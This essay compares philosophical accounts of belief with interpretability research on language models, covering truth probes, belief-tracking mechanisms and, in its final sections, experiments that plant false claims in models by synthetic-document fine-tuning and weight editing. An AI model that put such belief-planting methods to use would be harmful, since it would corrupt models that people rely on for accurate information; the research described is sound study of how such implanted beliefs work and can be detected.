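Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from research on implicit attitudes, which are likes and dislikes that psychologists measure indirectly, usually by how fast people sort words and pictures. Many psychologists explain them as associations. "Salt" makes people think of "pepper", but this link is not a claim about salt that could be true or false. Arguments should not change a mere association, which changes only when people experience different pairings. In "Attitude, Inference, Association" (2016), Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes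 do respond to arguments and are therefore unconscious beliefs with propositional structure.

One of his examples is an experiment by Bertram Gawronski, Eva Walther and Hartmut Blank (2005). Suppose you learn that Alan is unpleasant and then that Alan dislikes Bill. If implicit attitudes were only associations, Bill should seem worse because he is linked with two negative things, an unpleasant man and a dislike. But people's implicit attitudes were more favourable to someone in Bill's position than to someone Alan liked. The participants seem to have reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. In another experiment by Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin (2009), students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. The strong arguments made their implicit attitudes to African Americans more favourable than the weak ones did. An associationist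 could reply that strong arguments also tend to mention better things, but this doesn't explain the result about Bill.

In "Neither Fish nor Fowl" (2015), Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements", which he thinks are neither associations nor beliefs. On his view, they have enough propositional structure to take part in some inferences, but they respond to evidence too unevenly to count as beliefs. He cites evidence that the word "not" often has no effect on them, which would also explain Rozin's result with the label stating that there was no poison. Even the experiment with Alan and Bill fits Levy's description quite well. The effect depended on people forming their opinion of Alan before they learned whom he disliked, although the same conclusion about Bill follows in either order.

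Other studies also found that new information changes implicit attitudes in some cases but not others. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) described two imaginary tribes, one peaceful and one savage, and later told people that the descriptions had been the wrong way round. People reversed the preferences they reported, but their implicit preferences barely changed. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) told people about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things from them. When people then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children, their implicit attitude to him changed from unfavourable to favourable. A new explanation of the man's actions seems to have been more effective than simply telling people that the tribes' descriptions had been swapped.

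Levy's description fits these results best, but the results may reveal less about behaviour than either he or Mandelbaum needs. The same person can get quite different scores on these tests from one day to the next. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit attitudes and found little sign that changing the scores changed what people did. A score that responds to an argument may therefore not measure whatever makes a visitor grip the handrail.

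### Whether she believes that it is safe

Schwitzgebel, the dispositionalist from the first section, doesn't look for a hidden state behind the trembling. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010), he describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, sincerely concludes that all races are equally intelligent, and would defend this view against anyone. Yet she expects less of her Black students and is more surprised when one of them says something clever. Her statements respond to the research, but her expectations in the classroom don't. Schwitzgebel counts both as part of believing or not believing that the races are equally intelligent, so he treats this as a case of in-between belief, where he thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes it or that she doesn't.

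The claim that the visitor on the walkway believes the glass is safe may likewise have an indeterminate truth value on Schwitzgebel's view, even though the glass is safe. Suppose she sincerely says that it is safe, would bet a month's salary on it and lets her children run ahead, but trembles and can't make herself look down. Most of her dispositions fit the belief, so it would be natural to say that she has it. Now suppose that she calls her children back, plans her route to avoid the middle of each panel, and is surprised when a heavy man crosses without incident. Somewhere between these two situations, she becomes a borderline believer, as Carl was borderline bald. Someone who knew everything she would do and feel would have no further fact to discover about whether she believed it.

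An in-between belief differs from 50% confidence. Someone who thought the glass had an even chance of breaking would not step onto it or bet a month's salary that it would hold. She would also hesitate consistently, whereas the visitor's dispositions conflict.

Interpretationists have another reason to say that some beliefs are indeterminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett and Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, both accept that two incompatible interpretations of a person may be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. For example, on one interpretation the visitor is certain the glass is safe but has an unreasoning fear of heights, while on another she thinks there is a tiny risk and cares about it a great deal. If both predict her behaviour equally well, nothing else settles whether she is certain.

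Representationalists can give a more definite answer. If the visitor has a stored representation that the glass is safe and uses it in the right way when she reasons and decides, she believes it is safe. Her trembling has another cause, perhaps an alief or a second belief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum added in 2018 that a dispositionalist only describes the mixed pattern, whereas a representationalist can explain why it occurs.

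Contradictory beliefs are easier for a representationalist to explain if the representations are like sentences. A person can then store "the glass is safe" in one place and "the glass is dangerous" in another without noticing the conflict. But some philosophers think that beliefs are more like a map, on which moving a mountain automatically changes its distance from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how one map could show inconsistent beliefs. A person might need two maps, and the representationalist would then have to explain how they are related.

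This answer doesn't remove all the indeterminacy, because people can use a representation in more or fewer situations. The visitor might use "the glass is safe" when she talks and bets but not when she decides where to put her feet. There would then be a definite answer about whether the representation exists, but perhaps not about whether it is a belief. The patchy endorsements Levy describes raise this problem for every representationalist who doesn't simply call them beliefs.

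### How far a habit resembles a stale cache

Schwitzgebel also describes a driver who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed for repairs but keeps driving to it. Much like the shop's delivery program, he keeps using an old result after the facts have changed, although the new information is available elsewhere in the same system. Gendler's search for her wallet is similar, since her wallet was normally in her bag.

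The walkway is a worse match for a stale cache entry, because the entry was once correct, while most visitors have never learned from experience that glass floors break. In a 1960 experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, most babies who could crawl refused to cross strong glass over a drop, even when their mothers called them. People may have evolved or learned early in life to stay away from edges, which is usually wise. If so, the visitor's fear comes from a general rule that fails in an unusual place.

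Even the driver responds to his mistake in ways that the shop's program did not. When he sees the barrier, he knows at once that he has made a mistake, and he doesn't conclude that the message about the bridge was wrong. He can disown the habit by saying that he knew the bridge was closed. He can also guard against it, for instance by sticking a note to the steering wheel or practising another route until that becomes automatic.

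The shop's programmers can clear the whole cache with a single command, while the driver's habit may take weeks to change. They could also add a routine that compared each stored charge with the current tariff and deleted any that differed. The program would then detect and correct its own mistakes, though only of this kind. People sometimes miss their own mistakes too. Juliet may teach for thirty years without realising that she underrates some of her students, and she can't disown that reaction unless something draws her attention to it.

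A person who disowns a reaction does more than correct a stored entry. The visitor can believe the glass is safe, recognise that she is afraid, and believe that her fear is no reason to doubt it. This affects both what she says about herself and how she treats other people. If a friend at the edge asks whether it is safe to come out, she will say yes while still holding the rail.

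## Signs of true and false inside a language model

Psychologists can't look inside a visitor's head for a stored representation that the glass is safe, but researchers can read every activation in a language model. They can also change any activation and run the model on the same text again to see what difference the change makes. But they first need a way to find the relevant activations.

Researchers usually look for signs of true and false inside a language model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A researcher collects thousands of statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", and labels each one true or false. She feeds them to the model and copies the activations from one layer, usually those for the last token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total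 with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and threshold until most true statements score above the threshold and most false ones below it. She then tests the probe on new statements, giving it the model's activations but not the words.

The simplest version, the mean-difference probe, can be illustrated with two activations, although real models have thousands per token. Suppose the two activations average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −1), which researchers call a truth direction. A statement's score is twice its first activation minus its second. The two averages score 5 and 0, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5. A new statement with activations (2, 1) scores 3, so the probe labels it true.

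*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that sorted clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using activations from the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, so a wrong answer need not mean that the model failed to distinguish true from false. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a probe may read information that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose the metal valve of a sprinkler gets colder when it rains. A classifier could learn to detect rain from the valve's temperature, even though the sprinkler's controller doesn't use the temperature. Similarly, a probe could accurately read a person's beliefs from Stich's imaginary screen, which displayed them without influencing them.

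Early truth probes also had a more basic problem with negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements that contained no negations. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements and found probes that worked on datasets they weren't trained on. Negated statements also help distinguish truth from likelihood, because a true one, such as "Beijing is not in Peru", is often unlikely to be written. According to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, true statements were usually less probable than false ones in two such datasets, yet truth probes often still worked.

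### Four conditions for something like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation inside a model is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is right about most of the things the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because they want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. But when researchers test only settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties. The true statements might also be the ones that most Westerners believe, that scientists accept, or that are easy to check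 online. A probe that detected any of these properties could be just as accurate.

A representation is coherent if it treats related statements consistently. It should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and mark a claim and its negation in opposite ways. It should also treat combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" consistently with their parts. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation won't mark it as both even and odd. Coherence isn't enough either, since a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

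Uniformity means that the same representation works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly practical. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But a researcher who found its beliefs about cities would not know where to look for its beliefs about plants.

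A model uses a representation when the representation influences what the model writes in a way suitable for a belief. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining, that you want to stay dry, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model would normally recommend the umbrella. Suppose a researcher then changes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation has probably affected its recommendation.

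The umbrella case is a more demanding test than coherence. A system could give consistent verdicts on "it is raining" and "it is not raining" by looking both up in a table, without inferring anything. To choose the umbrella, the model has to combine a claim about umbrellas with the weather and what the person wants, the three things Chisholm said someone needs before they will carry one. But the test only works if researchers know what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two would write different things.

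Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. They trained probes on the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads (the "heads" of the title), which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was the weakest result, at only "moderate". The results were especially encouraging for individual heads.

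Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires only that a state play the basic causal role of a belief. This seems reasonable for such an undemanding account. Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief either, since people hold inconsistent beliefs too. But the shop's cached delivery charge had no connection with the other facts that should have changed it, and coherence is the closest of the four conditions to that missing connection. Moderate coherence is therefore a more serious weakness if, as Stich thinks, beliefs must be widely available for inference.

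### True, false and neither

The probes discussed so far can sort statements only into true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that such probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsity are opposite ends of one scale, so whatever isn't true must be false. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no information about it. The third is that the last token carries the signal for truth or falsity. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true or false until the word "Latvia", yet earlier probes confidently classified words like "the" and "city" as one or the other.

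Their own probe examines every token in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. It consists of three smaller probes, which separate true statements from all others, false statements from all others, and "neither" statements from all others. A formula then turns their scores into probabilities. In simplified form, it is:

`p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))`

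Here z is a score and k is one of the three labels. If the scores for true, false and neither are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 9% and 24%. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use conformal prediction, which lets a probe return more than one label when its prediction is uncertain. They can set this method so that, for example, the returned labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

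They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on three sets of statements:

| Subject | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| Uses of medicines | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |
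| Meanings of words | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging |

Their probe transferred best to subjects it hadn't been trained on. The older two-way probes did moderately well when they used only the last token but much worse on whole sentences, and they often labelled "neither" statements true or false with high confidence. Asking the models directly wasn't reliable either, because they tended to favour one answer. For example, one of the Qwen models answered "false" too often.

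Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for true and false were not opposites. Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, was well above the −1 that exact opposites would have. This would suit a system like Belnap's, in which evidence for a claim is separate from evidence against it.

However, some of this result may come from the way the probes work. Suppose that true statements have average activations of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" ones (0, 1). True and false are then exact opposites, but a probe for true statements has to separate them from the "neither" statements as well as the false ones. With groups of equal size, the mean-difference method gives (1.5, −0.5) for true and (−1.5, −0.5) for false, and the cosine similarity of these directions is only −0.8. Comparing true and false statements without the third group would give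 better evidence.

To find out whether the models used these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut each statement off before its final words, as in "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the activations towards or away from "true" and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed. A push might make all words more or less likely, so they also measured its effect on a random ending of the same length. Suppose that pushing towards "true" raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and that of the random ending by 0.2, and that pushing away lowers them by 0.4 and 0.1. The total change is 0.9 for "Latvia" and 0.3 for the random ending, so 0.6 of the effect is specific to the correct ending.

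They divided this specific effect by the unexplained variation so that they could compare models and subjects. At the strongest push, the average over all 48 combinations was 0.439 for their probe, 0.411 for a probe by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. Bürger's probe influenced the models almost as much as theirs but was worse at classifying new statements, so a direction's effect on the output doesn't show how well it tracks truth. The test also covers only a narrow kind of use. Making "Latvia" more likely after "The city of Riga is in" doesn't show that the model would use the fact to plan a trip to Riga.

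### Invented towns and Bikini Bottom

All the "neither" statements contain invented names, so the third direction may indicate only that the model has never encountered those names, not that a claim has no truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as a lack of support in the model's own information. That definition fits an unfamiliar name well, but it describes a form of ignorance. They say further work should check whether these statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. Of the five kinds of missing value in the clinic's records, the "neither" statements come closest to a gap in the system's information, although it is also debatable whether a claim about a town that doesn't exist is false or has no truth value.

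Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared invented names with well-known fictional ones. They also used 16 open models and took most of their statements from the same three subjects. They added claims such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (Bikini Bottom is the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob). They counted claims about both kinds of name as neither true nor false, but the models' training text probably included a lot about Bikini Bottom and nothing about the invented name Staakess.

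Statements with invented names and fictional statements produced different activations, so the models may not have a single signal for claims without a truth value. For cities, the average distance between the activations for true and false statements was 0.40. Statements with invented names were 0.58 from the true ones, and fictional statements were 2.28 from them. In the models' activations, made-up towns apparently resembled real ones much more than fictional places such as Bikini Bottom did.

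Dies and colleagues retrained their probe with one kind of "neither" statement relabelled as true. For word meanings, relabelling the invented words changed 40.6% of the probe's classifications, while relabelling the fictional ones changed less than 10%. For cities, the figures were 4.8% and 1.1%. They conclude that familiarity matters more than the form of the sentence. The fictional statements also differed from the others in their typical letter combinations, which may explain some of the distance. However, this difference in letter combinations was smallest for cities, where the distance was largest.

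Neither study included a case that could show whether a model represents indeterminacy. A better test would compare "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" with "A man with this much hair is bald", after the prompt has described a borderline head in detail. Both sentences use familiar words, but the one about stars has a definite answer that is unknown, while no information is obviously missing about the man's hair. If a probe gave "neither" for the hair but not for the stars, and the model's output no longer included requests for more information about the hair, there would be some reason to credit the model with the belief that Farah had about Carl.

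### A slot for Anna's belief

All these probes test for a general sign of truth. Other researchers have studied how a model stores a particular value, which is closer to running `raining = True` in a program.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele and colleagues found that the model stores both colours in the same format, which they call a value slot, with no tag marking "blue" as Anna's belief. A separate mechanism, which they call a router, works at the position of the question and selects which colour to use.

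To show this, they first found a few directions in the activations that controlled the stored colour in questions about Anna's belief. They then copied this part of the activations from another run into a question about reality. If the slot had been reserved for beliefs, this should have made little difference, but it moved the answer most of the way to the new colour. They did a similar test with the router and got the opposite result. Changes that switched the answers to questions about Anna's belief had little effect on questions about reality:

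| Effect across belief and reality | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the slot | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Changing the router | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

A text can also imply what Anna believes, as in "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue". When Steele and colleagues changed who had seen the painting in texts like this, the models' answer about Anna's belief changed in about 99% of cases. The same change made almost no difference when the text stated her belief outright. But both kinds of text filled much the same slot, so the models seem to work out the value in two different ways but store it in the same way.

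*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, finds the right answer about a story with several characters and objects. Suppose Ben fills a jug with milk and Anna fills a flask with tea. The model gives each character and object something like a number for its place in the order, so Anna is character 2 and the flask is object 2. It stores these numbers together in the activations for "tea". When someone asks what Anna thinks is in the flask, the model first looks back for the place where the numbers match, then looks back again to retrieve the word "tea". Programmers do much the same when they store an item's address and later use it to fetch the item.

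This is probably the closest thing in a language model to a variable with a value. It passes McDermott's test because nobody gave the parts suggestive names in advance. Researchers worked out what the parts did by changing them and observing how the model's answers changed. It differs from an assignment in a program in that training produced the mechanism, and the values are temporary activations that the model computes from the text and does not save for its next conversation.

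It is less clear that the mechanism gives the model any beliefs about the cup. When the slot contains "blue", the model has represented what Anna believes, but it need not believe this itself, just as a novelist need not share the beliefs recorded in notes about a character. Selecting "red" isn't enough either, because "in reality" refers only to the reality of the story. There was no actual cup, just as there were no actual blocks for Terry Winograd's program to move. The finding does fit Fodor's distinction between a state's content and the thinker's relation to it, because the model stores the colour in one place and selects how to use it in another. But according to Steele and colleagues, a companion paper found the same arrangement for fiction, the past and what might have been. A "belief box" would need to hold what the model itself takes to be true, not only what a text describes.

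It also isn't always easy to see the mechanism in a model's answers. Steele and colleagues asked questions like "What does Ben think Anna believes?", where guessing would be right half the time. Basic text predictors failed even with 32 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 36% with 3 billion parameters and 91% with 7 to 8 billion. But when a prompt led the basic models through the reasoning, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters got every question right, so their earlier failures apparently came from the way the researchers had asked.

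### Paris or New York

In the umbrella example, a representation had to affect what the model recommended. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In one example, they tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then ask what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before giving a final answer.

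They measured how prominent each city was in the model's activations as it reasoned. They copied the activations from one layer and position into a new run of the model, replacing those for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They repeated this for every layer and position, and defined a city's belief dominance as the proportion of points where it was present. For example, 100 positions and 80 layers give 8,000 points. If Paris is present at 2,000 of them and New York at 800, their scores are 0.25 and 0.10.

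Researchers tested Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B on factual questions and on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The scores predicted the model's final answer and changed with the prompt, for example when the prompt attributed a false claim to an encyclopedia or to an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers strengthened one answer's representation, the model gave that answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time. The models could also predict their own scores better than chance after seeing some examples.

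These results are good evidence that what the method measures affects the choice, which accuracy alone could not show. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt. A representation of Paris is not by itself a belief, because "Paris" is neither true nor false. The question supplies the rest of the claim, but the model might represent Paris only to reject it. Averaging over the whole passage reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a model could spend several sentences explaining why Paris is wrong.

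Some of the prompts also instruct the model to treat the user as "absolutely authoritative" if there is a conflict. One of these prompts then gives Spanish as the official language of Nykarleby, a town in Finland. If the model answers "Spanish" instead of "Swedish", it might have changed its belief, or it might be following instructions, just as a lawyer can argue from the premise that her client was at home without believing it.

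### Whether behaviour should come first

The philosopher Michael Bratman calls the lawyer's attitude acceptance. She treats a claim as good enough to act on for some purpose, whether or not she believes it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a probe can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Either kind of state can be accurate and fairly coherent, appear across many topics, and influence what a model writes, so a state could meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. The two differ in how they change. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical situation changes. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer would stop relying on her premise if she had to bet her house on it.

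Friedman and Duede also think researchers too easily find the concepts they are looking for. In the Othello experiments, classifying squares as black or white gave very different results from classifying them as "mine" or "yours". The description "widely believed by experts" might fit a so-called truth probe just as well as "true". They recommend starting with what models do in many kinds of conversation, using severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They compare this to studying how birds fly, which takes more than examining an ostrich feather in isolation.

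This objection is strong against relying on accuracy, but weaker against the studies that change activations. The umbrella test and the experiments by Steele and colleagues both depend on behaviour, because the researchers judge an internal change by what the model then writes. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but they complain that researchers test too few situations. The questions about Ben and Anna support this complaint, since one way of asking suggested that the smaller models lacked an ability and another showed that they had it.

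But behaviour also has rival explanations. A model that always repeats what experts believe will usually say what is true, and on most questions no conversation will distinguish it from a model that tracks the truth. Block's lookup table is an extreme case of this problem. In a more ordinary case, a model says "Spanish" after being told to defer to the user. Its answer alone doesn't show whether it still represents Swedish as correct, but its activations might.

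Probes can also help distinguish acceptance from belief if researchers vary the context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that whether a probe classifies a sentence as true can depend on related sentences that come before it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that context changes the truth direction, and changes it more when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. Probes might therefore be detecting what a model accepts for the moment, but they might also be detecting beliefs, which should change when earlier sentences provide evidence. To separate the two, researchers need to change what is at stake while keeping the evidence the same.

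Suppose a user asks a model to play a forager in a story where a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. During the story, the user mentions having picked one of these mushrooms in real life and being about to cook it. This message gives no evidence about whether the mushroom is poisonous, but it makes a mistake much more dangerous. We would expect a model that had accepted the claim only for the story to drop it and warn the user, but we would not expect this of a model that had come to believe the claim. Researchers could also run a probe on "this mushroom is safe to eat" before and after the message. If the probe classified the claim as true before the message and false after it, the probe was tracking what the model accepted. It would be a much better candidate for a probe of belief if it classified the claim as false throughout, even while the forager in the story kept recommending the mushroom.

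## A language model trained on a false baking temperature

In the mushroom story, the model goes along with a false claim because a user asked it to. Researchers have also tried to make models actually believe false claims. Because the researchers introduce the claim themselves, they know where it came from and can compare the model before and after they introduced it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 falsehoods in language models. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), although the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). They wanted to measure what they call belief depth, which is how much a planted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. A deep claim affects answers to related questions, survives challenges, and produces activations in the model that resemble those for true statements.

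They sorted the claims by how hard a model should find them to accept:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False version of an event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that they in fact rejected |
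| False version of an event after the data ends | 5 | A 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |

The baking claim counts as egregious, though it is much less absurd than some others in that group, such as the claim that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall.

### A prompt, an edit and 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting a claim, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation. Another language model wrote 20 prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing.

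The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It finds a layer that seems to hold the relevant fact and treats the weights there as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's representation of a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and the value is what the model retrieves for that subject. AlphaEdit calculates a small change that links the key to a new value and is meant to leave a large sample of other facts unchanged.

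The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents that all treat the claim as true. The researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. A language model used it to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained only on the generated documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

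### Why the edit resembles an assignment

Like the line `raining = True`, AlphaEdit replaces the value stored under one key. It also has one of an assignment's limitations. Suppose the software for an oven contains these lines:

```
cake_temp = 350
oven_limit = cake_temp + 100
cake_temp = 450
```

At the end, `oven_limit` holds 450, not 550, because the computer calculated it from the old temperature and the third line doesn't make it recalculate.

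Edited models often fail in a similar way. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about facts that depend on it. In *SUIT* (2025), the editing method AlphaEdit scored 1.000 when a question used another name for the subject of the edit, but 0.210 on logical consequences. It scored 0.482 and 0.000 on two kinds of question that combine the new fact with another one. For example, a model edited to make Rome the capital of France should also answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that giving a model the new fact in its prompt worked better, scoring 0.438 on RippleEdits with Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.168 for AlphaEdit.

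Editing a fact in a language model is only roughly like assigning a value to a variable. An assignment leaves every other variable unchanged, but AlphaEdit scored just 0.597 on one of the *SUIT* tests of whether it had left other facts intact.

### Ovens, bakeries and tuition fees

To test whether the false baking claim affected answers on related topics, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that didn't mention it. They had models write code for a smart oven, which should use the usual baking temperature. They asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which should be stricter if the ovens are hotter. They also asked for Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from several guesses), such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers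 left out the ambiguous answers.

Prompted and document-trained models used the planted claims widely, though less so with egregious claims in practical tasks. Edited models mostly did not use them. One claim was that traders unconsciously set prices using ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes in psychology and finance, the document-trained model cited this discovery as a reason for the demand. The edited model gave an estimate without mentioning it. AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it is designed for simple replacements and these claims had many parts, but it also did badly on RippleEdits, where the edits were simple.

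It is less clear that the document-trained models worked out these consequences themselves. The tuition estimate included a detail from the researchers' original description, an imaginary hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. The training documents may also have discussed many of the consequences. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but worse on indirect ones. So the claim's broad influence came partly from the variety of the training documents.

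*What happens when you train models on false facts* tested the baking claim in two smaller Llama models. Its author used a probe to estimate the probability that each model assigned to a statement, and excluded related statements that merely repeated the claim:

| Statements | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The planted claim | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.47 |
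| Related claims that it makes more likely | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.45 |

In the larger model, the planted claim became much more probable, but the probability of related claims barely changed. Another false claim, that mathematical results depend on where you are, did spread to related claims in both models. Whether a claim spreads therefore seems to depend on the claim as well as the method. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found that generated documents about subjects such as factory farming changed how models answered direct questions, but not how they behaved in other tasks.

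Training can also have effects that the claim doesn't justify. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the baking documents. Training on mathematics also reduced the gap, but training on ordinary dialogue didn't. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damage to a model's abilities and to the coherence of its preferences among the method's known limitations.

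### Telling the model that it has been misled

Slocum and colleagues then told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The Kansas amendment, which would have removed protections for abortion rights, failed in 2022, but the planted claim was that it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model gave the correct result, while the document-trained model repeated the false one. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, prompted models often gave up their claims, while document-trained models usually didn't, except for some egregious claims.

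More reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It rarely changed its position while reasoning. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still decided on 450°F.

Resisting an argument isn't always a sign of belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. Document-trained models changed their answers when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a model without that training changed its answers about as much when the search returned a detailed account of the falsehood. Both may have been treating the search result as evidence, or just following what they had last read.

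The models' training seems to have been even less sensitive to evidence. In one experiment, every document began with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. The warning made the models adopt the egregious claims less strongly but had little or no effect on the others, although the models could identify the documents as false when asked. A person who read 40,000 articles with that warning would be unlikely to believe them. But people also form beliefs without weighing the evidence, so a strange origin alone doesn't prevent a state from being a belief.

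The hardest cases were the egregious claims. One was an inverse-cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of the correct quarter. The model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Training had apparently not erased the correct law the way assigning a new value to a variable erases the old one. Which law the model used depended on the question, so on Schwitzgebel's account this looks like an in-between belief.

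Slocum and colleagues also ran a test much like the one with the poisonous mushroom. They compared document-trained models with a model told to pretend that a claim was true, in situations where a false answer would cause harm. The pretending model abandoned the false claim much more often when the claim was subtle or about earlier events. This is some of the best evidence that document training does more than make a model pretend. It is weaker evidence about the baking claim, because the researchers did not report the same advantage for egregious claims like it.

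### What the probes could still detect

The researchers also trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted ones. It usually classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most egregious claims. It did this for both prompted and document-trained models. Since prompted models often dropped their claims when challenged, the result supports Friedman and Duede's worry that a probe may not distinguish belief from acceptance.

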